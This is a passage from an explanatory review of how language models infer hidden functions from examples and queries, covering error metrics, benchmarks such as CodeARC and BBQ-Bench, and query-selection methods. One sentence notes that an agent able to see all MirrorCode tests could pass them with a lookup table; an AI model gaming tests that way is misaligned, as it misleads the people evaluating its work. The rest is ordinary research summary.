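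Small errors can also grow when a program's output becomes its next input. *Think like a Scientist* (2026) raises this problem for equations that describe how a system changes over time, because NMSE usually measures the error over only one step. Suppose a quantity grows by 5% per step and the program predicts 6%. Each one-step prediction is off by less than 1%, and the NMSE is about 0.0001. After 100 steps, the program's value is more than two and a half times too large.

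*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested more directly whether a neural network trained on planetary orbits had learned the underlying law. The researchers trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, then used symbolic regression to find the law its predictions implied. They got a different, nonsensical law of gravitation for each sample of solar systems. When they did the same with a model that learned from the planets' true states, they recovered the correct law every time.

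A program with the wrong formula can still be useful. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search*, looked for an equation that predicts how long lithium-ion batteries last, a problem with no known true formula. Their equation takes one measurement from the first 100 charging cycles and consists of two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. On 40 batteries not used to fit it, its typical error was about 20% of the battery's life. That is accurate enough to be useful to a manufacturer, even if the equation doesn't describe what happens inside a battery. Researchers who write programs for real neurons are in much the same position, since they have no known true formula either.

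### Pass marks and graded scores

A pass mark reduces degrees of correctness to a yes or no, which is easy to understand and hard to inflate with partial credit. This is also the right test for some purposes. A program that will replace working software has to be correct, and one that is right on 95% of inputs may be no better than one that is right on none.

A pass mark, though, loses too much information when the aim is to describe an unknown function. GPT-4's program and the sudden jump both pass in FIND, although one is about 35 times closer to the target by FIND's measure. In the string tests, a program that mishandles only words beginning with z could fail, just like one that returns nonsense. If two models both fail on most functions, their pass rates can't show which came closer.

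Graded scores also help the investigator choose which candidate program to improve, since early candidates are nearly always wrong. Xie and colleagues compared fixed numerical rules with a language model's judgement for deciding which equations to keep. The numerical rules did slightly better on 74 physics equations and gave more consistent results from run to run. On one standard physics problem the language model chose surprisingly badly, apparently because it couldn't use small differences in error to tell similar equations apart.

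One graded score is not enough, and scores with the same name can have different definitions. Xie and colleagues and Shojaee and colleagues both report a measure written as Acc with a subscript of 0.1. For Xie and colleagues, it is the share of test points that a formula predicts to within 10%. For Shojaee and colleagues, a formula scores 1 if it predicts every point to within 10% and 0 otherwise. GPT-4's program would get 0.95 by the first definition and 0 by the second.

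*L2G-SR* (2026) reports NMSE, whether the worst error is within 1%, and how many edits would correct the formula, but it first discards the 5% of test points with the largest relative errors. This keeps a few extreme points from dominating the results, but it would also remove nearly all the evidence against GPT-4's program, reducing the squared error divided by the variance from 0.101 to less than 0.0001. Discarding these points could also hide errors in a small region where the function behaves differently.

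Formulas can also receive partial credit. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) reports term recall, the share of the true formula's terms that a method has found, alongside a stricter score for the whole formula. A method could raise its recall by including as many terms as possible, so it helps to count the wrong terms as well, as Xie and colleagues do for two oscillator equations.

High partial scores can be misleading when one output is much more common than the others. Only about one in 22 ten-digit numbers is prime, so a program that always answers "not prime" is right more than 95% of the time without testing any number. FIND's NMSE has a built-in baseline, the program that always returns zero. A score based on the share of correct outputs needs a similar baseline, such as a program that always returns the most common output.

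## Why many programs fit the same examples

GPT-4's program for the hyperbolic tangent conflicted with outputs that GPT-4 had already seen, so a more careful investigator could have rejected it by comparing it with those outputs. This check can't distinguish between programs that reproduce every example but differ on other inputs. Such programs always exist when the number of possible inputs is unlimited.

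### Examples alone can't settle the choice

Suppose the target function takes three numbers, and the investigator makes three queries:

```
f(1, 0, 0) = 3
f(0, 1, 0) = -10
f(0, 0, 1) = 5
```

The obvious guess, 3a - 10b + 5c, fits all three queries. So does the same formula with abc, 2abc or 3abc added, because the product abc is zero in each query. For any target function, endlessly many programs fit a finite set of examples, because a program that fits will still fit after someone adds a line that changes its output on an input nobody has tried.

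One program that fits the examples is a lookup table that stores them and returns zero for everything else. In MirrorCode, a benchmark in which AI agents rebuild existing software, an agent that could see all the tests could pass them with such a table. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gives this as the reason for hiding tests.

The examples also can't rank the programs that fit, because each of these programs reproduces every example perfectly, though noise complicates this. In Chan and Cotterell's account, an example multiplies a program's prior probability by 1 if the program reproduces it and by 0 if not, and the remaining probabilities are then scaled up to total 1. So if an investigator considers 3a - 10b + 5c a thousand times as plausible as the version with abc before making any queries, that ratio should be the same after these three.

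So the choice between programs has to come from the prior or from more queries. The query (1, 1, 1) separates the two formulas, since one gives -2 and the other -1. But adding abc(a - 1) instead of abc gives a new rival that also passes this test. More queries can eliminate any particular rival but never all of them. Chan and Cotterell prove a matching result for an ideal version of their method that treats programs as the same if they agree on a fixed set of test inputs. This version returns a wrong program exactly when some wrong program had a higher prior than the right one and also fits every query made.

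A good prior can make up for many missing examples. In late 2025, Wu, Zhang and Zhang built BBQ-Bench, a set of 20 hidden functions on numbers and strings. Gemini 3 Pro identified one of them, 3a - 10b + 5c, in three queries. Three is the fewest that can determine three coefficients, so none of the queries tested whether the function was linear.

Queries only help if the rival programs give different outputs for them. In another BBQ-Bench function, the letter that comes first in alphabetical order moves forward one place in the alphabet, the second moves two places, and so on. GPT-4.1 kept trying strings whose letters were already in alphabetical order. For 'ace', the correct rule gives 'beh', but so does a simpler rule that moves each letter by its position in the string. The string 'eca' would have distinguished the two, since the correct rule gives 'heb' and the simpler one 'fed'. GPT-4.1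 settled on the simpler rule and didn't try an unsorted string until its 19th query. It then failed to detect that the output contradicted its rule.

Some behaviour is practically impossible to discover through queries. *ProgramBench* gives coding agents a program they can run, along with its documentation, and asks them to rebuild it. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a critique of the benchmark, points out that the tests for one program, a tool for biological sequences, cover two undocumented commands, hrum and kfreq. An agent is unlikely to type either name by chance, so a copy without these commands would match everything the agent could reasonably be expected to see.

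### How CodeARC works

CodeARC shows how often this problem causes a model to fail. Wei and colleagues took its functions from three public collections of programming problems: 78 from HumanEval+, 131 from MBPP+ and 905 from APPS. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are mostly simple exercises, while APPS includes competition-style problems. The functions are 2 to 74 lines long. Wei and colleagues left out each problem's written description.

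The investigator starts with ten examples, whose inputs GPT-4o wrote, and can make up to 20 queries of its own, for a total of 30 examples. It can also call the testing oracle twice. If its first program fails, the investigator sees how the program and the target function differed on the oracle's input, and can use any remaining queries before submitting a second program. If the second program also fails, the attempt ends, so the investigator can use feedback only from the first call.

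The oracle uses two existing tools, Pynguin and Mokav, and chooses inputs separately for each candidate program. A fixed test set uses the same inputs for every program, so it is more likely to miss an unusual mistake.

Each function appears in two versions of the benchmark, making 2,228 problems in all. One version shows the function's name, such as `is_palindrome`, and the other calls every function `solution`.

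Of the first programs written by o3-mini, the best of the 18 models tested, 68% fit the starting examples but only 39% passed the oracle. Among those that fit the examples, 640 (42%) were still wrong.

In the 640 cases, o3-mini chose a wrong program from the many that fit the examples. This count doesn't measure how many of the problems are ambiguous, because in principle nearly all of them are. In another 722 problems, its first program didn't reproduce even the ten starting examples. Ambiguity can't explain those failures, since the examples were enough to show that the program was wrong.

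### A check for duplicates

Wei and colleagues print one session in full. The target function takes a list and returns True or False. The ten starting examples include [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], which gives True, and ['apple', 'banana', 'apple'], which gives False. The model guessed that the function checks whether all the items are different, and tested this on ten more lists. All ten results fit the guess, including those for lists with negative numbers, lists with empty strings, and a list containing both 1 and 1.0, which Python treats as equal.

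The model then wrote a program that compares every pair of items. This is the same program with different variable names:

```python
def compare_pairs(items):
    for i in range(len(items)):
        for j in range(i + 1, len(items)):
            if items[i] == items[j]:
                return False
    return True
```

The oracle rejected it with the input [1, 2, 3, 4, [5, 6], [5, 6]], a list that contains other lists. `compare_pairs` returns False here, but the target function stops with an error. The model worked out that the target probably used a Python set, a collection that keeps only one copy of each item. To store an item in a set, Python first computes a number from its contents, called a hash. It refuses to do this for lists, because their contents can change later. The model's second program compares the length of the list with the length of the set, and it passed:

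```python
def compare_with_set(items):
    return len(items) == len(set(items))
```

All 20 lists the model had seen before the oracle's reply contained only items that Python can hash. The model had even tried a list of tuples, which resemble lists but can't change, so Python can hash them. Both programs fit the English description "checks a list for duplicates", and some users would prefer the rejected one because it also handles lists of lists. The target function's error on lists of lists may well be an accident of how someone wrote it. Wei and colleagues don't report how many of the 640 wrong programs failed only on unusual inputs like this one.

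The oracle's reply didn't remove the ambiguity either. Here is a third program, which is not from the paper:

```python
def stop_at_first_repeat(items):
    seen = set()
    for item in items:
        if item in seen:
            return False
        seen.add(item)
    return True
```

A program that goes through the list in order and returns False at the first repeat also gives the right result for all 20 lists and fails with an error on the oracle's input. But on [1, 1, [5, 6]] it returns False at the second 1, while `compare_with_set` fails with an error. Nothing the model had seen distinguished the two programs. The model wrote `compare_with_set`, a common one-line way to check for repeats in Python, and this turned out to be right.

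### What a function's name adds

Showing a model the function's name doesn't change the examples, so any improvement must come from what the model learned in training. All 18 models did better when shown the names. The table gives the percentage of functions that nine of them solved.

| Model | Names hidden | Names shown | Difference | Average examples seen, names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 52.7 | 59.5 | 6.8 | 16.0 |
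| o1-mini | 47.7 | 53.2 | 5.5 | 21.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.3 | 49.8 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.8 | 39.0 | 5.2 | 24.6 |
| GPT-4o | 28.7 | 37.8 | 9.1 | 25.2 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 26.7 | 38.6 | 11.9 | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.8 | 29.2 | 13.4 | 28.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 13.7 | 19.3 | 5.6 | 28.6 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 4.8 | 11.0 | 6.2 | 29.3 |

The names raised GPT-4o's score by almost a third and o3-mini's by about an eighth. The ranking of the models stayed much the same, and Wei and colleagues conclude that reasoning from examples matters more than the names.

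This comparison probably understates the role of prior knowledge, because a model that isn't shown the name can still recognise a familiar task from its inputs and outputs, as it did with the duplicates. The names may also have helped by prompting the model to recall code, since the three collections are public and it could have seen the functions in training. Such recall wouldn't help with an unpublished function.

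Even when given the functions' names, o3-mini failed on about 40% of them. A name like `is_palindrome` indicates what a function is for, but not whether it ignores capitalization or what it does with an empty string.

Wu and colleagues found a similar effect by accident. In BBQ-Bench, a model shows that it has found the function by predicting the outputs for a list of test inputs. GPT-5.1 had the examples 'jav', which gave 0, and 'pabee', which gave 1, and its leading hypothesis was that the function checked for repeated letters. After receiving the test inputs, many of which contained 'ab', it switched to the correct rule, which is whether the string contains 'ab'. Both rules fit the two examples. The test inputs came without outputs, but they revealed which rule the test's writer had in mind.

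### Larger budgets and extra training

Extra examples helped less than one might expect. Wei and colleagues varied the total number of examples available to o3-mini and o1-mini, and averaged the results over both versions of the benchmark.

| Model | 10 examples | 20 examples | 30 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 51.3% | 53.8% | 56.1% |
| o1-mini | 43.7% | 49.6% | 50.5% |

With a limit of ten, the model has only the starting examples and can't make any queries. Allowing 20 queries raised o3-mini's success rate by less than five points.

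The oracle seems to have helped more. o3-mini's first program was right in 38.9% of problems, and its final program in 56.1%. If these figures come from the same runs, the second attempt corrected more than a quarter of the failures. Success rates also rose with the number of oracle calls for all four models that Wei and colleagues tested this way.

Ashok and colleagues object that this makes the task too easy. The oracle uses its knowledge of the target function to find revealing inputs and to decide when the investigator has finished, which they found are the two things models do worst. Someone examining a real black box has no such help. They could compare the outputs of both programs on random inputs, but this would expose the mistake in `compare_pairs` only if one of those inputs contained a list inside a list.

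Wei and colleagues also trained a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, on 5,405 made-up functions. GPT-4o, which could see each function's code, demonstrated how to choose queries, explain them and write the program, and Llama learned to imitate it. Llama's success rate rose from 19.3% to 25.3% with names shown, but only from 13.7% to 15.0% with names hidden. The training apparently improved Llama's use of names more than its ability to infer a function from examples. Ashok and colleagues found that training on these demonstrations worsened results on their own benchmark, PAU, which has no oracle.

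### Do strong models know which programs people write?

Many programs can fit the same examples, but this may not matter much in practice. People wrote the functions in CodeARC, and people rarely add pointless terms or special cases. A model trained on enough code might pick the fitting program that a person would have written.

There is good evidence for this on simple functions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.5% on BBQ-Bench, well above the 12 MIT first-year students who tried the same tasks. Ashok and colleagues also gave it 80 short list-processing programs from an earlier benchmark, and its descriptions of 87.5% of them earned a perfect score. *RevengeBench* (2026) found that models asked to reconstruct the code of game-playing programs could recover much of a program's behaviour just from records of its play.

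Results are less encouraging for harder functions. Chan and Cotterell gave six small open models (at most 32 billion parameters) a single example of each CodeARC function, with names hidden, and took the most common behaviour among each model's programs. Without any queries, this behaviour was correct for only 14% to 22% of the functions. The models were also overconfident, since the most common behaviour was correct far less often than its share of the probability implied. Chan and Cotterell add that CodeARC's functions may not be the ones people find most plausible, in which case the models' priors could match human judgement better than they match this benchmark.

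Results on PAU suggest that stronger models have the same difficulty. For about a quarter of the functions, even the best answer from any model showed incomplete understanding. A better prior would mainly help with failures caused by too little exploration, which made up 48.7% of those Ashok and colleagues classified. It would do less for the 43.3% in which the model accepted a hypothesis that its own examples contradicted. For example, Claude 4 Opus had seen that 'ABC' gave False but still concluded that the function returned True for any string with a capital letter.

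Leading models from late 2025 and 2026 appear to have no published CodeARC scores. Wei and colleagues' leaderboard still lists only the original 18 models, and Chan and Cotterell's best result, 41.5% with names hidden, came from Qwen2.5-32B with a better way of choosing queries. o3-mini's 52.7% is therefore dated, and today's best models would probably do much better.

The nearest recent comparison is *ChiProgramBench* (2026), which asks agents to rebuild hardware circuits by experimenting with their inputs and outputs. The agents using GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did far better than the other four. Across all six, only 14.8% of attempts passed every test even when the agents knew the circuit's purpose and the role of each pin, compared with 12.0% when the purpose was hidden. The 432 attempts were split evenly between the two conditions, so the difference is 32 passes against 26, which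 could easily be chance.

A model that succeeds by knowing what people tend to write is using a prior, so it is no exception to the argument. Its success depends on the target being the kind of function that people write. That is a reasonable assumption for a spreadsheet formula or a programming exercise, but a much less safe one for a neuron, which nobody wrote and which may respond to a combination of things that no programmer would put in one function.

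An investigator can also report more than one program. *RevengeBench* suggests that future methods should recover a range of plausible programs instead of just one. For the duplicates function, the report could include both `compare_with_set` and `stop_at_first_repeat`, along with [1, 1, [5, 6]] as a query that would distinguish them.

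## Choosing which inputs to try

In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) studied what a learner can achieve with different kinds of question. A *membership query* asks whether a particular item belongs to an unknown set. For functions, this is an ordinary query, which runs the target function on one input. An *equivalence query* proposes a complete answer, and the reply is either "yes" or an input on which the answer is wrong. CodeARC's testing oracle gives replies of this kind.

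Equivalence queries can be far more powerful than membership queries. Suppose a function returns 1 for one secret four-letter string and 0 for everything else. There are 456,976 such strings, and an investigator limited to membership queries might have to try nearly all of them. An equivalence query proposing the program that always returns 0 would immediately reveal the secret string, since it is the only counterexample. Real black boxes, however, don't come with an oracle that answers equivalence queries. Angluin also compared equivalence queries with learning from random samples, which would almost certainly miss the secret string.

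### Random examples and chosen queries

Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, tested whether language models learn more from queries they choose than from random examples. They gave GPT-4o three kinds of black box:

- **List programs.** There were 100 of these, including one that returns the third number in a list.
- **Formal languages.** These are rules for building strings, such as "some number of As followed by the same number of Bs". There were 46.
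- **Utility equations.** These come from economics and score a basket of goods. The model names two baskets and learns which one scores higher.

The utility equations all have the form

```
U = (a_1 x_1^r + a_2 x_2^r + ...)^(1/r)
```

where x_1 is the quantity of the first good, a_1 is its weight, and r controls how easily one good can replace another. The model knows this form and has to work out the weights and r.

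In the passive version of the experiment, GPT-4o received between 2 and 100 random examples. In the active version, it received 10 random examples and then had up to 50 rounds. In each round, it could try an input, check a predicted output or stop. A judge model rated its descriptions of the programs and languages, and the score for the equations measured the error in the constants.

For comparison, Geng and colleagues ran Bayesian inference algorithms from earlier research. These algorithms update the probability of each rule in a defined family as examples arrive. They are a near-ideal standard only if the family includes the correct rule.

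With random examples, GPT-4o started ahead of the Bayesian algorithms on programs and languages, possibly because it started with information about which rules are common. However, it stopped improving after about 10 examples, while the Bayesian algorithms kept improving. When GPT-4o chose its own queries, it improved steadily on all three kinds of black box. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1 also did better with their own queries in nearly every case.

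On the formal languages, part of this gain may have come from learning that some strings didn't fit the rule. Queries could show this, but the random examples were all strings that fit. A model that sees only valid strings can easily settle on a rule that is too broad.

Choosing queries made no difference on a fourth kind of black box, a board game with a hidden winning condition. For each query, the model had to make up a board and a move. Geng and colleagues suspect that this made it too hard to test unusual cases.

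The gain could come from better data or from the process of choosing it. To separate the two, Geng and colleagues gave GPT-4o's queries and their outputs to a fresh run of GPT-4o, which did worse than the run that had chosen them. Llama 3.3 did about as well with GPT-4o's queries as with random examples, or slightly better, but worse than with its own queries. The Bayesian algorithms didn't consistently benefit from GPT-4o's queries. The queries seem to have helped mainly because they tested GPT-4o's hypotheses at the time, not because they were especially informative in general. Psychologists have found that people also learn less from tests that someone else chose.

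The fresh run may also have done worse because it had reasoned less, since it received the data without the analysis that GPT-4o had written along the way. When GPT-4o could analyse its results every five queries, its score rose from 43.4 to 50.8 on programs, from 24.1 to 34.7 on languages and from 34.8 to 38.0 on equations. Making it state its hypothesis in Python helped only with the equations.

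### Overcomplication and overlooking

Geng and colleagues also looked at why GPT-4o failed when it had only random examples. Two experts classified 20 very low-scoring answers for each kind of black box. Of the program failures, 17 were *overcomplication*, in which the model reads too much into the examples and proposes a needlessly complex rule. Of the equation failures, 16 were *overlooking*, in which the model makes too little use of the examples and gives a vague or poorly reasoned answer. The language failures included 8 cases of overcomplication, 11 of overlooking and one of neither.

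One program returns the third number in a list. GPT-4o answered that the function sorts the list and then returns the third number. This conflicts with the first example, where the list [97, 53, 5, 33, 65, 62, 51] gave 5. Sorting that list first would have given 51.

The printed example of overlooking has the same problem. The true equation had weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, with r = 0.4. GPT-4o answered with weights of 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, with r = 0.5, and said this was a good fit after "testing various combinations". For the first comparison, GPT-4o's formula gives about 46 for the first basket and 53 for the second, but the black box had ranked the first one higher.

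So the two labels may describe wrong answers better than they explain what caused them. In both cases, as with GPT-4's program for the hyperbolic tangent, the examples already showed that the answer was wrong.

Choosing which inputs to try helped most with the simpler programs and the more complicated equations. For example, a few well-chosen inputs can rule out an unnecessary sorting step, but a program with ten operations leaves many more possibilities to test.

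### Tests that can only confirm a guess

Investigators often waste queries on inputs that can't prove their guess wrong. In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told participants that the numbers 2-4-6 fit a hidden rule and asked them to find the rule by proposing other triples. Many guessed "even numbers going up by two" and tried triples like 8-10-12. The real rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Every triple that fits the guess also fits the rule, so these tests could never show that the guess was too narrow. The triple 1-2-3 would have shown it. GPT-4.1 made a similar mistake in BBQ-Bench when it kept trying strings already in alphabetical order.

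Tests that fit the guess can still be useful. If the guess is "any increasing numbers" and the real rule is "even numbers going up by two", trying 1-2-3 exposes the mistake, because it fits the guess but not the rule. In *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) credit this point to the psychologists Klayman and Ha. The paper presents 100 games designed so that the natural first guess is too narrow. For example, the hidden category might be animals, while the three starting items are all vertebrates. The model has to try something outside its guess, such as an insect, to discover that the category is wider.

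GPT-5.2-Chat did best of the 12 models, solving 75% of the games. It expected only 27% of its tests to fit its guess. DeepSeek-V3.1 did best among the models that don't reason at length before answering, solving 41%. The models in that group expected between 66% and 82% of their tests to fit. Across all 12 models, those that ran more tests that they expected to fit generally solved fewer games (a rank correlation of -0.78).

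*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined whether changing a model's tests would improve its results, which this correlation doesn't show. It used number triples like Wason's and two prompts based on advice that had helped people. One told the model to try a triple that was the opposite of its last one in some respect. The other asked it to find two rules, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't. The prompts raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%, figures that match the averages for the six set-ups in which the model reasoned at length. In the five without such reasoning, the two-rule prompt reduced the average from 19% to 13%.

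### Do models adapt their queries?

A good investigator should use each output to decide what to try next. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*, tested this with ORACLE, a benchmark first released in 2025. It has 96 black boxes, including algorithms, logic circuits, physical systems, ciphers, puzzles and opponents in simple games. In most tasks, the model explores for 10 or 20 turns and then predicts outputs for new inputs, without having to write a program. OpenAI's o3 did best of the 19 models, with accuracy above 70% on most of the easy black boxes and around 40% on most of the hard ones.

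Yin and colleagues then ran the circuits and ciphers in two ways. In one, the model received each output before choosing its next query. In the other, it chose its queries without receiving any outputs until the last turn. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3-mini and o4-mini scored almost the same either way.

This doesn't contradict Geng and colleagues, who compared chosen queries with random examples. Queries planned in advance can be much better than random inputs even if the model never changes the plan. A fixed plan may also be good enough for some ciphers and circuits. For instance, a single query containing the whole alphabet is enough to work out a cipher that always replaces each letter with the same other letter.

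The printed sessions suggest that the plans were often poor. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro began investigating a zigzag cipher by encrypting single letters. The cipher rearranges the letters of a message, and one letter can't be rearranged, so these queries revealed almost nothing.

On a circuit with eight inputs, o4-mini started with every input off and then mostly switched on one at a time. Yin and colleagues call this inefficient, but they recommend nearly the same plan in their appendix and treat it as sufficient for circuits without long chains of gates. It can fail even for a single gate. An AND gate is on only when both of its inputs are on, so one connected to inputs 1 and 2 will stay off throughout this plan, and so will one connected to inputs 3 and 4. The investigator has to switch on at least two inputs together to tell the two gates apart.

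Doubling the turns to 20 and allowing a second attempt at each answer raised average accuracy by more than 10 points on algorithms, circuits and puzzles, but made little difference on the other three kinds of black box. University students solved all the easy ciphers with 10 turns, compared with 64% for the best model. On hard algorithms, the students scored only 3%, while the best model scored 53%. Some of these comparisons cover only two or three black boxes. The models are from mid-2025, and current ones may plan better.

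### Choosing the most informative query

Chan and Cotterell take the choice of queries away from the language model. The model only writes candidate programs, and a calculation finds the input on which those programs disagree in the most useful way. The method works as follows:

1. Draw 64 test inputs from the input distribution.
2. Ask the language model for 64 programs that fit the examples so far, and discard any that don't.
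3. Run the remaining programs on the test inputs, and group together those that give the same outputs on all of them.
4. Give each program a weight. The weights start out equal, so a group's share of the total weight is its share of the programs.
5. If one group holds more than half of the total weight, stop and return any program from that group.
6. Otherwise, find the test input with the highest expected information gain and run the target function on it.
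7. Set the weight of every program that predicted a different output to zero, rescale the other weights, and go back to step 5.

If too few programs are left, the method prompts the language model for new ones, including all the examples so far. The model is now more likely to write programs that fit the recent examples, which would distort the weights. To correct for this, the method divides the probability the model gave each new program's text before any queries by the probability it gives that text now.

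Expected information gain measures how much an output should reduce the uncertainty about which group is right. An output that had a probability of p carries log2(1/p) bits of information, so surprising outputs carry more. The expected gain from a query x is the average over its possible outputs:

```
gain(x) = sum of p(y) * log2(1/p(y)) over all predicted outputs y
```

Here p(y) is the total weight of the programs that return y when given x.

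Suppose the investigator knows that f(2) = 4 and has three candidates: x squared (weight 0.5), 2x (weight 0.3), and x + 2 (weight 0.2). The table shows what each candidate would return for four possible queries.

| Query | x squared (0.5) | 2x (0.3) | x + 2 (0.2) | Expected gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 3 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 1.485 |
| x = -1 | 1 | -2 | 1 | 0.881 |
| x = 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.722 |
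| x = 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The query x = 3 is best because each of the three candidates gives a different output there. Its expected gain is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.737 + 0.2 × 2.322 = 1.485 bits. Querying x = 2 again would give no new information.

If f(3) is 6, only 2x matches and the method returns it. If f(3) is 7, all three candidates are wrong and the language model has to propose new ones, such as 3x - 2.

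The query x = 0 is worse because it is slower and can make the method stop too early. If f(0) is 0, the method discards x + 2, which raises the weight of x squared from 0.5 to 0.625. This is more than half, so the method stops and returns x squared, even though 2x fits the examples equally well.

In *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, Barnaby, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead pick the query whose least helpful answer would eliminate the largest share of programs. In the example, this also leads to x = 3, since any of the three predicted outputs eliminates two of the three programs. Chan and Cotterell tested a similar worst-case rule that treated all programs as equally likely. It needed slightly more examples than their own method and was about as accurate.

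### A limit on the number of queries

Chan and Cotterell also prove a limit on how many queries the method needs before it stops. The limit depends on how much information a query is guaranteed to provide, even if the most likely output comes back. In the example, querying x = 3 guarantees one bit because its most likely output has a probability of 0.5, while querying x = 0 guarantees only 0.32 bits because its most likely output has a probability of 0.8.

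The correct group always predicts the right output, so it survives every query. Each time, the rescaling divides its weight by the probability of the output that came back. If a query guarantees g bits, this probability is at most 2^(-g), so the weight of the correct group grows by a factor of at least 2^g. Suppose this group starts with a weight of p, which is no more than a half, and every query guarantees at least g bits. The correct group will then pass one half, unless the method has already stopped, within

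```
log2(1/(2p)) / g, rounded down, plus 1
```

queries. For a correct group that starts with a weight of one in a thousand, this comes to 12 queries if each guarantees 0.75 bits, and 26 if each guarantees 0.35 bits.

With random testing, an investigator would need to run the target function on about 300 inputs to have a 95% chance of catching a program that is wrong on 1% of inputs.

The formula limits only the number of queries. A wrong group can pass one half before the correct group does, and the method will then stop within the limit and return a wrong program.

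### Results on CodeARC

Chan and Cotterell tested the method on CodeARC with function names hidden. They compared it with CodeARC's standard agent, which chooses its own queries and can use the testing oracle. Their method never used the oracle. The table shows the percentage of functions solved with one starting example. In the last three columns, the method makes no queries, random queries or the most informative ones.

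| Model | Standard agent | No queries | Random queries | Most informative queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 13.4 | 14.6 | 15.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 13.0 | 17.9 | 20.0 | 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.9 | 16.8 | 21.3 | 23.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.0 | 21.7 | 35.3 | 33.5 |
| Olmo3-7B | 6.3 | 15.9 | 24.3 | 24.1 |
| Ministral-8B | 23.9 | 13.6 | 15.6 | 17.1 |

The method beat the agent with five of the six models. Olmo3-7B gained the most, rising from 11% to 33% with ten starting examples. The method also usually needed fewer examples, and the largest difference was with Qwen2.5-7B, which needed 10.5 fewer per function. The exception was Ministral-8B, which did better as an ordinary agent, by 7 points with one starting example and 4 points with ten.

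The most informative queries guaranteed an average of 0.70 to 0.99 bits of information each, depending on the model. Random queries, and queries chosen to look different from earlier ones, guaranteed only 0.31 to 0.52 bits. The difference had little effect on accuracy. For two of the models, random queries did slightly better, though within the margin of error. Chan and Cotterell explain that accuracy depends mostly on whether the language model writes a correct program. If it does, almost any sensible way of choosing queries will find that program within a few rounds, and the most informative queries save about one example per function.

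Much of the improvement over the agent therefore seems to come from sampling many programs and comparing their behaviour. The clearest case is Olmo3-7B. Returning the most common behaviour among its programs, without any queries, raised its score from 6.3% to 15.9%, which is more than half of the total gain.

The method uses fewer queries but more computing. It sampled about 110 programs per function and called the language model 32 to 78 times, compared with 5 to 10 calls for the agent. The extra computing is worthwhile when a person has to supply each output, but less so for a neuron in a small network, which a researcher can run thousands of times with almost no computing.

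### Stopping on a wrong program

The method often stops too early. Chan and Cotterell report that runs returning a program used an average of only 2.3 to 2.7 examples out of a possible 30, including the starting example. Fewer than 2% of runs reached the limit with a program that still fit.

Stopping when a group passes one half is unreliable because the weights come from the language model's overconfident prior. A model can write the same wrong program repeatedly. Suppose all 64 programs fit the starting example, but 40 of them misread it in the same way. The wrong group starts with 62.5% of the weight, so the method returns it without making any queries. The correct program may be among the other 24, and one query might have been enough to find it.

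Most of the query budget goes unused, so the obvious remedy is a higher threshold, which would make the method test the leading group against the alternatives. That wouldn't help if every program in the sample made the same mistake, but more varied samples might. Changing the prompt and the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, shifted accuracy by 7 to 18 points depending on the model, while changing the query rule shifted it by at most about 6.

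The method can also discard the correct program. Barnaby and colleagues describe a program that counts the payments over five dollars in a handwritten ledger, using a neural network to read the digits. If the network reads a 0 as an 8, the correct program's count will be one too high, and an ordinary method will permanently reject the program because it disagrees with the user's answer. Their tool, SmartLabel, keeps several possible readings of each unclear digit and rejects a program only if none of them makes its output match the user's answer. It found the intended program in 98% of 112 tasks, compared with at most 65% for earlier methods. The errors here are in the candidate program, but a single wrong output from a noisy target function would also make Chan and Cotterell's method discard the correct program, by reducing its weight to zero.

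In 13% to 49% of Chan and Cotterell's runs, depending on the model, no sampled program fit all the outputs. Better queries can't solve this, since there are no candidates left to choose between. Sampling more programs helps, and accuracy was still rising when they increased the sample from 64 to 256.

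## Searching for a program that fits

The simplest approach is to ask the model for one program and submit it. This often fails, as it did for o3-mini on most of CodeARC's problems. But running a program on the examples takes almost no compute and uses no queries, so the investigator can write many programs and discard the ones that fail, or keep revising one until it passes.

### Sampling and repair

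In *Hypothesis Search*, Wang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023) separated proposing a rule from writing code for it. They asked GPT-4 for 64 possible rules in English and had it condense these into eight, because testing one rule could cost $1.50. GPT-4 then wrote eight Python programs for each of these eight. If no program reproduced all the examples, they gave GPT-4 the wrong outputs and error messages and had it revise its programs, for up to three rounds.

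They tested this on 100 puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another. GPT-4 solved 17 puzzles when it gave the answer directly, 23 when it wrote 64 programs without English rules, and 30 with the full procedure. Repair accounted for six of those 30.

GPT-4 sometimes failed to find a correct rule and sometimes failed to turn one into a working program. It wrote 64 rules for each puzzle, but these included a correct one for only 49 puzzles. When people picked out the correct rule, GPT-4 turned it into a working program for 33 of the 49. On 89 text-editing problems, its programs fitted all the examples 94.3% of the time, with or without the English rules.

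In this study, ARC programs that fit all the examples also gave the right answer on new grids, with one exception. In CodeARC, 42% of the programs that fit were wrong. An ARC grid can have hundreds of cells, so a wrong program is unlikely to match several grids by luck. CodeARC's oracle also searches for inputs that expose mistakes, while ARC checks programs only on each puzzle's own test grids.

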